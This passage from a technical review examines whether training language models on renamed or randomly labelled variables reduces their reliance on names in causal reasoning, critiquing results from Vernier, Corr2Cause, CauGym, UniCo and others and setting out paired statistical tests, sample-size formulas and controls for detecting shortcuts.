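The gap shrank because accuracy on the questions with placeholders rose, not because accuracy on the originals fell. Before training, the models had evidently made poor use of the information left in the renamed questions. Some of the remaining gap may be unavoidable, because some renamed questions may be as unanswerable as the one about the dropped glass.

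It's less clear that the renamed training questions caused the improvement. In the comparison of training methods, which used 200 CRASS questions, Qwen2.5-7B started with a gap of 34.0 points. Training on CLadder originals alone cut it to 28.0, and dropout consistency cut it to 25.5. Training on both forms left a gap of 27.0 in that comparison and 24.0 in another. Practice with CLadder in any form may therefore account for much of the transfer. Testing a model trained only on originals would settle the question, but the larger test didn't include one.

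Results on e-CARE were much weaker. On 1,000 questions, the full method reduced the gap from 20.7 to 18.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.2 to 22.4 for Qwen2.5-14B. In a sample of 200, Qwen2.5-32B's gap grew from 19.5 to 22.0, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 24.0 to 17.8.

When Yu trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on all three benchmarks together, the CRASS gap fell to 5.5 points for both models. A small gap on CRASS is not obviously desirable, because a model can get an unanswerable question right only by luck or by having learned what CRASS answers tend to look like. CRASS is also so small that a test on 200 of its questions leaves at most 74 for training, and any overlap between the training and test questions would let the model memorise answers.

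### Where the training failed

Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, learned little from training, though its accuracy on the original and renamed CLadder questions became equal. Accuracy fell from 58.5% to 55.0% on the originals and rose from 54.0% to 55.0% on the renamed questions. When Yu trained a different set of the model's layers, accuracy was 49.0% on both versions.

Mistral-7B had the opposite problem. With the standard settings, it answered 98.0% of the original and 99.5% of the renamed questions correctly, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 52.5% to 16.0%. Lowering the learning rate and stopping training early kept the GSM8K score at 45.5%, but accuracy on CLadder was then only about 60%, and the CRASS gap stayed at 37 points. The reported CLadder gap of 0.5 points for this version is not very informative, because Yu chose the stopping point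 partly because the gap on the same test questions was near zero. Fifty steps later, the gap was −7.0 points.

Among the smallest models, Qwen2.5-1.5B failed and Qwen2.5-3B succeeded, which Yu interprets as a minimum size for success within the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-3B's gap was 0.5 points both before and after training, so its success consisted of higher accuracy (88% on both versions) and changes inside the model. Gemma-2-2B's gap closed, from 9.5 points to −2.0, and its accuracy rose on both versions, but its internal measurements didn't follow the pattern of the successful models.

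### Is the information missing or misread?

These internal measurements are meant to explain why renaming lowers accuracy. The model's internal representation of the renamed question may lack content the model needs, or the content may be there but the model fails to use it as it does when the original names are present. Yu argues for the second explanation and calls it "representational misalignment".

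A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and revises it layer by layer. The final state at the last token of the prompt determines the first token of the reply. In Qwen2.5-7B, training made these final states more alike for the two versions of a question. It also reduced the average difference between the two answer probabilities from 0.155 to 0.074 with augmentation alone and to 0.028 with the penalty. This is the penalty's clearest effect, but it is expected because the penalty trains the model to reduce almost exactly that difference.

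Yu also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a hidden state. The probe learned to identify a variable name in the story from the final state of the original question, choosing among the 11 most common names and "other". Yu then tested it on the final state of the renamed question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right 48.0% of the time before Vernier's training, 69.5% afterwards, and 69.0% after augmentation without the penalty.

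A probe can identify names that aren't in the prompt because the renaming leaves clues, such as the word "coffee" in the earlier example. The higher score is good evidence that training didn't close the gap by making the model discard the story. But it doesn't show that the model had the information needed for the answer, which depends on the causal graph and the probabilities, not on the story's topic. A probe for the graph and probabilities would be more relevant. Recognising the story could even be a shortcut, if the model has learned which answers usually go with it. Before training, the probe did better on Phi-3-mini (61.5%) than on Qwen2.5-7B, yet Phi-3-mini was one of the failures.

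### Copying a hidden state

Probes show what information can be read from a hidden state, but not how the model uses that information. Activation patching tests how the model uses it by changing the state. Yu ran the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on an original question and saved the hidden state at the last token, about 80% of the way through the layers. Yu then ran the model on the renamed question, replaced the state in the same place with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. For comparison, Yu also copied in states from other questions.

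| State copied from | Answers matching those to the originals (%) | Accuracy on renamed questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing copied | about 86 | 53.5 |
| The same question | 97.0 | 60.5 |
| A random question | 68.5 | 51.0 |
| Another question with the same predicted answer | 96.5 | 62.0 |
| Another question with the opposite predicted answer | 17.5 | 41.0 |

Yu compares the 97.0% agreement with the 68.5% for a random donor, a difference of 28.5 points. The more natural comparison is with no copying, a figure that the paper doesn't report but that can be estimated from the significance test for the same model and questions. A gap of 16 questions in 200 with a p-value of 0.004 implies that the model answered the two versions differently on about 28 questions, so its answers already agreed on about 86%. Copying the matching state therefore raised agreement by about 11 points.

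A state from an unrelated question worked just as well when the predicted answer was the same, so by this depth the state seems to contain mainly the answer. The experiment therefore shows where the answer is stored but not how the model reached it. Because the copied information came from the original question, the result would also be the same if renaming had removed everything useful from the renamed question's own state.

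Yu also tried to correct the renamed states with a single formula, fitted on 500 pairs of questions to convert them into the original states. Adding the average difference changed nothing. A more flexible linear formula lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on renamed questions from 54% to 48%, and the best of many alternatives still left a gap of 5.0 points. Yu concludes that the misreading differs from question to question. But a formula would also fail if the renamed states lacked the answer, so this result doesn't favour misreading over loss.

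The accuracy scores are better evidence that the untrained model could have used the renamed questions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on them rose from 54.5% to 75.5% after training only on questions with ordinary names. That training included no placeholders, so the model must already have been able to follow them to some extent. Much of its difficulty was with answering CLadder questions in general, with or without ordinary names.

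These results don't show that the trained models reason about causes, and Yu says that closing the gap can't prove it. The same training also closed Qwen2.5-7B's gap on logic puzzles about the order of objects, with 95% correct on both the original and renamed versions, so its effect can't be specific to causal structure.

On CLadder, the trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B each answered all 57 renamed intervention questions correctly, without writing out any calculation. They may have learned the right calculation for each type of question, or they may have learned a shortcut, which is to compare two of the stated percentages. In the coffee question, for example, 66% is more than 42%, so the answer is yes. The shortcut ignores causal structure and works equally well whether the prompt mentions coffee or X2.

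## Training on random symbols in synthetic causal problems

Vernier's renamed questions always used X1, X2 and so on. Such symbols have no meaning, but a model can still learn to rely on them if every training problem uses them in the same way. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported an early example. It introduced Corr2Cause, the set of questions about correlations on which Sgouritsa and colleagues later tried PC-SubQ. Its variables are the letters A to F, so remembered facts can't help a model answer. When the researchers changed the letters, one fine-tuned model's F1 fell by 62.3 points.

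### Letters that keep their places

Jin and colleagues built the questions from every possible causal graph with two to six variables. A claim, such as "A directly causes B" or "there is a common cause of A and B", counts as valid only if it holds in every graph that is Markov equivalent to the original. The training set has 205,734 questions.

They fine-tuned 17 models and tested each on ordinary test questions, on questions with the claim paraphrased, and on questions with the alphabet reversed, so that A became Z and B became Y. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for four of the models.

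| Fine-tuned model | Ordinary questions | Paraphrased claims | Reversed alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 92.0 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |

A model that answered "yes" to every claim would score 26.4, so GPT2-Large kept very little of what it had learned. These models are all old, but the mistake in the training data is just as easy to make now.

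Jin and colleagues suggest that the models had instead learned to associate certain phrases, including "for D but", with the answer "no". That phrase comes from a single template, "is a cause for D, but not a direct one", and few claims of that type are valid. The cue may therefore have been the template rather than the letter D.

The graphs' construction suggests another cue. To rule out cycles, arrows run only from a lower-numbered variable to a higher-numbered one. If the letters follow the numbers, "B directly causes A" is always wrong, and a model can reject it without reading the correlations. Reversing the alphabet reverses this rule. RoBERTa-Large MNLI, the most robust of the models, still accepted about 70% of the valid claims about direct causes after the reversal, so it can't have relied mainly on alphabetical order. It failed on indirect causes, accepting only 30% of the valid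 claims in one template and 18% in the other.

The reversal changes the alphabetical order of the variables and also introduces U to Z, which never appeared as variables in training, so some of the fall may come from unfamiliar symbols. Shuffling A to F among themselves would separate the two effects. The order of mention stays the same, because a question that used to list "A, B, C" now lists "Z, Y, X". A model that treats earlier-mentioned variables as causes could do so just as well after the reversal.

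The problem arises because Jin and colleagues removed relabelled copies of causal graphs. There are 3,781,503 causal graphs over six named variables, but 5,984 if graphs that differ only in their labels count as one, and the data set keeps one of each. Avoiding near-duplicates is sensible for a benchmark, but a model trained on this data sees each causal structure with only one arrangement of the letters.

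### Why many labels are better than one

When two variables cause a third, a training set with fixed letters might contain only A → C ← B. A model can then reduce its training error by learning that C is the common effect. Adding A → B ← C and B → A ← C makes each letter the common effect a third of the time, so the letter no longer helps identify it. The correlations between the variables still identify the effect in all three versions.

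The same holds for larger graphs. Randomly assigning $n$ symbols to the variables makes every possible arrow between two symbols equally likely, as in the recitation baseline calculation, so the model has no stable graph to memorise.

A short argument shows that relying on the symbols can't pay when every arrangement is equally common. Let $p_\sigma(y)$ be the probability that a model gives to the correct answer $y$ when arrangement $\sigma$ assigns the symbols. Then

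$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma} p_\sigma(y)\right) \le \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma} -\log p_\sigma(y)$$

The right side is the model's average error. The left side is the error it would have if it averaged its answers over all the arrangements, and so ignored which symbol stood where. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% under half of the arrangements and 50% under the others, its average error is 0.40. Giving the correct answer a probability of 70% every time would reduce the error to 0.36.

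Logic has the same symmetry. The formula "(p or q) and not p" can be made true by setting p to false and q to true. Swapping the two letters throughout doesn't change whether a solution exists, so learning something specific to the letter p doesn't help a solver trained on many relabelled copies.

Six variables can be named with different letters of the alphabet in 165,765,600 ways, so in practice no training set contains every arrangement. A model that sees the same questions several times could use the odd variable names to recognise each question and recall its answer. Drawing new names on each pass through the data would prevent this.

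Random symbols also don't remove other cues, such as the wording of the claims. Paraphrasing the claims hurt RoBERTa-Large MNLI more than changing the letters did, and relabelling wouldn't have helped with that. Training on random symbols also doesn't penalise a model for relying on real names when they reappear, for the same reason that training on Vernier's placeholder copies doesn't.

### The closest thing to a direct test

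To find out whether random names help, one would train a model twice on the same problems, once with random names and once without. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, come closest to doing this for causal questions. Their data set, CauGym, starts from randomly generated causal graphs of ten variables and names the variables in one of three ways:

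- meaningful names with plausible relations
- meaningful names with random relations (in one question, traffic congestion affects appearance)
- random four-letter strings such as "jqrv" and "noja"

The questions cover seven tasks: finding the average effect of an intervention, its effect on the group that actually received a given treatment, its direct effect with intermediate variables held fixed, its natural direct and indirect effects (the parts that bypass or pass through an intermediate variable), and the probabilities that a cause was necessary or sufficient. Most answers need both a yes or no and a number to four decimal places.

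Chen and colleagues first briefly trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which brought its accuracy on CaLM's versions of these tasks to 51.0%. They then compared five ways of continuing the training.

| Method | What the model learns from | Accuracy on CaLM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Correct worked solutions | 70.2 |
| DPO | Pairs of good and bad solutions | 52.4 |
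| KTO | Single solutions marked good or bad | 57.4 |
| PPO | Rewards for its own correct answers | 92.1 |
| GRPO | The same rewards, compared with the average of its own responses | 93.5 |

OpenAI's o3, now an old model, scored 55.4%. But at least one of the gold answers is wrong. In the question about traffic, appearance is "high" with probability 0.4358 when congestion is low and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question is whether, for people with low congestion, a high appearance would have been more likely if congestion had been high. It would have been much less likely, but the gold answer is yes, with an effect of 0.3847, because the solution subtracts in the wrong order. The gold answer to the earlier CaLM question about income and job title also has the right size but the wrong sign.

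If this is typical, it could explain why o3 scored 84% on average effects but only 30% on effects for a particular group, and why training helped so much on the group questions. The model trained with GRPO scored 90%, perhaps partly because it learned the benchmark's convention. For another test set, a language model reworded the traffic question to ask whether a high appearance would be less likely, which makes "yes" correct. A larger version of R1 scored 8.2 points higher on the reworded questions overall.

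### With and without the random strings

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report a GRPO run that used only questions with meaningful names. They list its scores beside those of a run on mixed names that had no reward for laying out its reasoning in the required format. The meaningful-names run had that reward, so their main GRPO model is a fairer comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent for all three. The main model's 91 is an average over the seven tasks, calculated from the paper's error analysis.

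| Test | Mixed names (main model) | Mixed names, no format reward | Meaningful names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaLM | 93.5 | 94.1 | 89.1 |
| A common cause needs adjusting for | 86.5 | 83.4 | 76.3 |
| Two needed premises missing | 86.5 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| Reworded, with no mention of the task type | about 91 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
| Two irrelevant premises added | 92.0 | 90.5 | 87.9 |
| Reworded | 85.7 (averaged with PPO) | 86.8 | 76.0 |

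Training only on meaningful names gave lower scores on five of the six tests. The largest fall, about 38 points on questions that don't mention the task type, is the hardest to interpret, because scores on that test evidently vary a lot for other reasons. Dropping the format reward lowered them by about 26 points with no change in the names, although the paper calls this effect marginal. The falls of about ten points on questions with a common cause and on reworded questions are more believable, because the two runs with mixed names had similar scores on those tests.

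Chen and colleagues conclude that random symbols make a model rely less on superficial meaning. But the model trained on meaningful names may have done worse simply because the tests also contain four-letter strings, which it had not seen in this stage of training. If a third of the questions that require adjusting for a common cause use such strings, and this model did as well as the main one on the others, a 10.2-point fall overall would mean a fall of about 31 points on the questions with strings. Training on strings would then have helped only with questions that contain strings. Separate scores for the three kinds of names would show which explanation is right.

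The amount of training data may also differ. If the researchers simply left out the questions with four-letter strings, the model trained on fewer questions. They don't say how many it trained on, or whether "meaningful names" includes questions like the one about traffic. If it does, this model had already trained on relations that contradict common sense, so the comparison measures only what the random strings added to that training.

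The main GRPO model improved less on benchmarks that CauGym doesn't imitate. Its accuracy rose from 57.7% to 71.9% on CLadder, from 43.3% to 47.2% on CLEAR, which tests understanding of causal graphs, and from 80.3% to 80.5% on CausalProbe-E. The scores don't show what the random strings contributed, because Chen and colleagues ran these benchmarks only on the main model.

### Varying the names along with everything else

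Dai and colleagues varied their training problems much more. Their data set, UniCo, has 66,603 training examples covering 18 types of question across Pearl's three levels. Apart from the types that concern only the graph, each question comes as symbols, as a Python program and as a story based on a news article, encyclopedia paragraph or narrative. Shuffled labels are a small part of this variation. They fine-tuned three small models on UniCo and, for comparison, on CauGym and on CDCR, a data set adapted from CLadder. The table gives average scores on seven other benchmarks.

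| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 59.6 | 56.8 |
| CDCR | 53.6 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| CauGym | 60.2 | 63.3 | 57.3 |
| UniCo | 68.1 | 68.7 | 62.0 |

CDCR raised Qwen3-4B's score on CLadder from 71.2 to 82.0 but lowered its average over the seven benchmarks by almost five points. High accuracy on CLadder after training on it is therefore weak evidence that a model can answer causal questions in general, which is also a reason for caution about Vernier.

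Corr2Cause, with its original letters as variable names, was one of the seven benchmarks. UniCo raised Qwen3-4B's F1 there from 32.3 to 47.7, although its training problems include the causal graph, which the model has to infer from correlations in Corr2Cause. This gain is better evidence of a transferable skill than a high score after training on Corr2Cause would be. CauGym also raised the score, to 39.4, so the improvement doesn't depend on anything unique to UniCo. Dai and colleagues didn't report a test with the alphabet reversed.

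One controlled experiment varied the form of the questions. With 5,000 training examples each time, a version of Qwen3-4B trained on a single form gained 20.4 points on average when tested on that form but only 7.6 on the other two. The forms differ in notation and wording as well as in naming style, so this experiment can't show what the names contributed. No run used fixed labels while keeping everything else the same.

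Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 35.4% of the symbolic questions correctly, compared with 16.1% of the programs and 19.8% of the stories. These scores overstate any advantage of symbols over stories, because the five types of question about the graph alone exist only in symbolic form, and most of them are easy to get right by guessing. Without them, the model's accuracy on symbolic questions is about 28%, which cuts the gap between symbols and stories roughly in half.

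### Random names in very small models

Another line of work trains models on many examples of a single rule. For transitivity, the premises might be "A causes B" and "B causes C", and the question would be whether A causes C. Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues trained models with 67 million parameters from scratch on such examples in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024). Deshmukh and Gupta report that these models could generalise to more complex causal structures in *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning* (2026).

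Deshmukh and Gupta applied a similar method to Gemma 3 270M, a small pretrained model, with 50,000 examples for each of two rules: transitivity and a rule about when two variables are independent. The variables had random names of one to three characters in training and eight to ten in one of the tests. Ordinary fine-tuning failed. The model trained on transitivity answered "yes" to all 50,000 questions in five tests, and the one trained on the independence rule nearly always answered "no".

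Their remedy is to add a "semantic loss" that penalises answers that contradict the graph. For transitivity, the training error becomes

$$-\log p(y^\star) - \lambda \log c$$

where $p(y^\star)$ is the probability of the correct answer, $\lambda$ rises from 0.05 to 0.30 during training, and $c$ is the probability of "yes" if a path exists and of "no" if it doesn't. But that is the correct answer, so $c$ and $p(y^\star)$ are the same number (apart from a tiny constant that prevents numerical errors). The sum is just $(1+\lambda)$ times the ordinary error. The added term gives the model no new information, and AdamW, the optimiser they used, largely cancels out changes in the overall size of the error. If the formula matches the code, the models must have behaved differently for some other reason.

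The remedy did not produce good results with unfamiliar names either. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 10,000 questions with longer names. The figures for the untrained model and for always answering "no" are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 65.6 |
| Untrained Gemma | 64.6 |
| Semantic loss, trained on independence | 63.6 |
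| Semantic loss, trained on transitivity | 62.8 |

The model trained on transitivity had learned something, since it answered "yes" to 54% of the true claims and 33% of the false ones, compared with 35% and 20% for the untrained model. But it was still far from applying this simple rule reliably, so training with random names wasn't enough to teach it the rule. The experiment doesn't show whether random names helped, because every training run used them.

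### Turning ordinary questions into abstract ones

Synthetic problems can have random names from the start, but existing questions have to be rewritten. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite them. GPT-4o-mini receives a question and its worked solution, with instructions to act as an "anonymizer" and extract an abstract version of both. The researchers wrote separate requirements for CLadder and for PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions.

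This could avoid the broken sentences that Caliper's word replacement produced, because a language model can recognise that "drink coffee" and "drinking coffee" refer to the same event. But according to the paper, the method depends on identifying the events accurately, which is harder when it's unclear where one event ends and another begins. If the rewriting merges two variables or loses a premise, the gold answer may no longer be right.

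The paper reports that the method needs relatively few examples and strongly improves results on questions unlike those used for training. These gains can't be attributed to renaming alone, because the anonymizer abstracts the whole question and its reasoning steps, not just the names. The method has so far handled only questions with two possible answers. The paper also warns that the method may suppress useful context, as replacing the nouns did in the question about the dropped glass.

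## How to tell whether a shortcut has been removed

A smaller renaming gap is the usual evidence that training has weakened a model's reliance on names, but the gap can shrink without any improvement in reasoning. Suppose that before training, a model answers 62% of the original questions and 54% of the renamed ones correctly, on a test where the correct answer is "no" for 54% of the questions in both versions. If the model learned to answer "no" to every question, it would score 54% on both versions and the gap would close.

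| After training | Original names (%) | Placeholders (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with placeholders rises | 86 | 85 | 1 |
| Accuracy with original names falls | 55 | 54 | 1 |
| The model guesses at random | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The model always answers "no" | 54 | 54 | 0 |

Only the top row is a success. The bottom row, where the model always gives the same answer, looks almost the same as the row where accuracy with original names falls, so the two accuracies aren't enough to tell them apart. Scoring the "yes" and "no" questions separately shows when the model is giving a constant answer, because it gets 100% of one group right and 0% of the other.

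These failures happen in practice. Yu found that, at the standard learning rate, Phi-3-mini was giving the same answer to every question within 50 training steps. Among the models Yu trained only on CLadder, Mistral-7B had the largest fall in the CRASS gap, from 38 points to 21. Half of that fall came from a drop in accuracy on the original questions, from 79.5% to 71.0%.

### Scoring the same questions in pairs

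A small gap can also hide many changed answers. Let $b$ be the number of questions that a model gets right only with the original names, and $c$ the number it gets right only with placeholders. For $N$ questions,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{N}$$

The gaps and p-values that Yu reports for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 CLadder questions imply that $b$ fell from 22 to 6 after training, while $c$ rose from 6 to 10. The gap went from 8 points to −2, but the model still got 16 questions (8%) right under one set of names and wrong under the other. A model that ignored names completely would have no such questions, so a report should give $b$ and $c$ as well as the gap.

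McNemar's test uses these two counts. If the names made no systematic difference, each changed question would be equally likely to add to $b$ or to $c$. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would then be about 0.004, while for 10 to 6 it would be 0.45.

Questions whose results don't change have no effect on the exact McNemar test. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives two examples in which one classifier scores 99.7% and another 99.6% on 10,000 items, a difference of ten items. In the first example, 11 items are classified correctly only by the better classifier and 1 only by the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. In the second, the counts are 25 and 15, and the p-value is about 0.15.

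Many researchers replace the exact coin-toss calculation with an approximation when enough items have changed. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), for example, does so for 25 or more. The choice can matter even on a large benchmark. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models that differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. Such a result is weak evidence of a difference, because the choice of test determines whether it falls below the usual 0.05 threshold.

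Pairing also makes the estimate of the gap more precise. Yu's 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from 3 to 13 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from unrelated sets of questions would widen it to about −2 to 18, which includes zero.

A small test can easily miss a real gap, so a high p-value after training doesn't prove that the gap is gone. The interval is more useful. For the trained Qwen2.5-7B it runs from −6 to 2 points, so a gap much above 2 points is unlikely, at least on questions like these. Showing that training shrank the gap requires an interval for the change itself. A gap measured at 5 points (p = 0.04) before training and 4 points (p = 0.10) afterwards may not have changed.

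### How many questions a test needs

Kotawala gives a formula for the number of paired questions. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it becomes

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap to detect and $d$ is the share of questions whose correctness changes. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning a real gap of this size would give a significant result four times out of five. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $d = 0.15$, the formula gives about 460 questions. This $d$ is realistic, since correctness changed on 14% of questions for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B.

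| Gap to detect (points) | Questions needed if 15% change | Questions needed if 30% change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 230 |
| 5 | 460 | 930 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 5,900 |

Many of Yu's tests have 200 questions, and a test of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 7.5 points or more. An accuracy near 50% on such a test has a standard error of 3.5 points, so its 95% interval extends about 7 points either way. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warns that small test sets can reveal only large improvements in language research generally.

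Some software makes it easy to plan a test with half the questions it needs. Several standard calculators give the number of questions for two unrelated samples, which a user may then multiply by one minus the correlation between the paired scores. Kotawala shows that for accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this gives 515 questions, when the test needs 1,028.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but CLadder reuses its stories and sentence templates. If a model has trouble with placeholders in one story about vaccines, it will probably have trouble in the next. For groups of $m$ questions whose results have correlation $r$ within a group, the required number of questions grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)r$. With 20 questions per story and a correlation of only 0.05, it rises from 460 to about 900.

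Yu's results may show this effect. In three random samples of 200 CLadder questions, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B had an average gap of 6.2 points. The standard deviation was 5.2, about twice what independent questions would produce, but three samples are too few to be sure. Resampling whole stories instead of single questions is a safer way to calculate the interval.

### Controls and the errors they catch

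Statistics can show that a gap has shrunk, but not why. The table lists controls that help to explain the change.

| Control | Error it catches | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs held out of training in every form | The model memorised the correct graphs | High scores on new data from old graphs, low scores on new graphs |
| Naming styles held out of training | The model learned one notation | The gap returns with VAR_A or invented words |
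| Benchmarks the model hasn't trained on | The model learned one benchmark's habits | Scores rise on that benchmark only |
| One alteration at a time | The wrong alteration gets the credit | Training without the alteration works just as well |
| The same amount of extra, unaltered data | More practice looks like a benefit of altered data | Ordinary data give the same improvement |
| A program that reads the answers | A model acting as judge makes mistakes or favours a format | Scores change when the judge changes |
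| Tests of other abilities | Training damaged the model | Scores in mathematics or general knowledge fall |

CARE's published evaluation lacks several of these, including held-out graphs and separate runs for each alteration.

Researchers often overlook the control of training on extra unaltered data instead of edited examples. Huang and colleagues found that adding edited copies to 1,700 ordinary examples, for a total of 8,300, improved the model, but 8,300 ordinary examples worked at least as well. Without this control, the edits would have looked useful. One likely reason the edits did no better is that the copies repeat most of the original wording. The set with edited copies had about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. *CORE* (2022), which generates edited examples automatically, includes the same kind of control.

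Vernier's comparison with training on originals alone lacks this control. The paired version trained on 1,500 questions in two forms, or 3,000 prompts, while the other version trained on only the 1,500 originals. A fairer comparison would train the other version on 3,000 different original questions. The paired version without the penalty scored 3.5 points higher on the originals, which might reflect extra practice, or chance in a test of 200 questions.

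A program that reads answers may not recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format. Suppose an untrained model answers 60% of questions correctly but uses the required format only 80% of the time. If the program counts unreadable replies as wrong, the model scores 48%. Training that taught only the format would then appear to raise accuracy by 12 points. The untrained model should therefore get a clear example of the format, and the report should state how many replies the program couldn't read.

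Tests of other abilities need enough questions too. After Vernier's training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.5 points lower in school mathematics and 5.5 points higher in general knowledge, on tests of 200 questions each. Either change could be mostly noise. Yu says these tests are too small to confirm that the models kept their abilities, although they were large enough to reveal Mistral-7B's collapse in mathematics.

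### Removing the evidence and keeping the names

Training data alone can't always identify the shortcut. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove that for any learning algorithm there are problems where a reliable rule would be 90% accurate everywhere, yet the algorithm does no better than chance on some new data. The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data, but no single model can do well in both.

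A model could learn to answer causal questions from the variable names if the names and the premises always pointed to the same answer. Someone has to teach it that names shouldn't decide the answer, and renaming the variables is one way to do that.

Puli and colleagues also suggest a test that does the opposite of renaming. It destroys the real evidence but keeps the suspected shortcut, so any accuracy above chance must come from something other than the evidence. For a CLadder question, this would mean deleting the probabilities and the causal statements while keeping the names and the final question. If a trained model still beats chance, it must be using the names, the wording or the frequency of each answer. Every premise has to be deleted, because any left in would also raise the score.

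One test for a table of records is to shuffle the entries within each column separately. Every column would keep its heading and values, but all relations between columns would disappear. A model that still returned the correct graph would be using the headings or recognising columns by their values, which is one possible explanation for CARE's scores on permuted tables. If the prompt includes graphs from discovery algorithms, the algorithms would have to run again on the shuffled table.

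### Limits of altered training data

A model trained on edited examples can learn to rely only on what the editors changed, as in the earlier example of edited verbs. Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that training on such incomplete edits can lead to higher error than training without edits.

The same could happen with causal questions. If every edited copy reversed the answer by exchanging two percentages and never by changing the causal graph, a model could get every training question right by comparing the percentages. It would fail on questions where a common cause explains the difference between them.

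Edited data can strengthen an existing shortcut. In ordinary inference data, words such as "not" appear mostly in contradictions, and Joshi and He found that this pattern was stronger in the edited data. On examples where a negation word doesn't signal a contradiction, models trained on edited data were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

The benefit also depended on the model and the size of the training set. Edited data improved results on a different inference dataset only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. The edited data made little difference to BERT (60.2% compared with 59.7%) and hurt RoBERTa, which had more pretraining (70.0% compared with 73.8%). These models are old, but the results suggest we shouldn't assume that a method that helps a small model will help a stronger one.

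More varied edits worked better even when the total number of examples stayed the same. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) later reported that training on freer rewrites of film reviews worked better than training on minimal human edits on most tests from other sources. Training on human edits still worked better on tests made of human edits, perhaps because the training and test examples resembled each other. For the same reason, a renaming method will look better than it is if the test uses the same style of placeholder as the method.

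Joshi and He also point out that edits that keep the answer prevent a model from reacting too much, while edits that change the answer prevent it from reacting too little. Renaming keeps the answer, so it only prevents a model from reacting too much. A test should therefore include pairs of questions that use the same names but have different correct answers because an arrow is reversed or a probability is changed. A model that has learned to ignore too much will give the same answer to both questions in a pair.

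### The cost of ignoring names

Names are often informative, so a model that learns to rely less on them may lose useful knowledge. Yu's test on e-CARE, whose everyday questions depend on what the nouns mean, comes closest to a direct measurement and showed no sign of a loss. After the models were trained on CLadder in both forms, accuracy on 1,000 original e-CARE questions went from 80.2% to 80.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 82.4% to 83.0% for Qwen2.5-14B.

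That is reassuring about placeholders but not about permuted names, because a model trained on permuted names learns that real names can be misleading. Dong and colleagues didn't test CARE on unfamiliar networks with correct names, where excessive distrust of names would show.

A model that ignored names would lose the most accuracy when data are scarce, judging by an experiment in which Ma and colleagues had models predict numbers from tables. Correct names raised R² by 0.343 with five examples, but by only 0.04 with 100. This is an estimate of what the names are worth, since Ma and colleagues didn't train any model to ignore them.

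In causal discovery, names matter most where data can't determine an arrow's direction. For such arrows, Mohsin and colleagues found that names improved F1 by 0.083 over coin flips (95% interval 0.019 to 0.146). For arrows whose direction varied across resampled datasets, names added only 0.004 over choosing the direction that appeared most often in the data. This second result came from three other networks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

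Trusting variable names can also cause errors, because one wrong causal direction can rule out the true graph. Relying on data can rule it out too. In one of Mohsin and colleagues' experiments, the set of candidate graphs estimated from data included the true graph in only 3 of 80 planned tasks.

A good test should therefore reward a model for using names when they are reliable and for ignoring them when they aren't. One version would give the model the same records under three sets of headings: correct names with a statement that they are accurate, placeholders, and shuffled names with a warning. The table shows the F1 scores that three kinds of solver would get on the Asia network with unlimited data. The scores are for solvers that leave out any arrow whose direction they can't determine and don't work out which shuffled name belongs to which column.

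| Headings | Weighs names and data | Ignores names | Recites the familiar graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Placeholders | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Shuffled, with a warning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.14 on average |

Judging solvers by the renaming gap, the drop in score when placeholders replace variable names, would penalise the best solver here. Its score drops by 0.23, while the score of the solver that ignores names does not change. Some drop is correct whenever the names supply information that the data lack.

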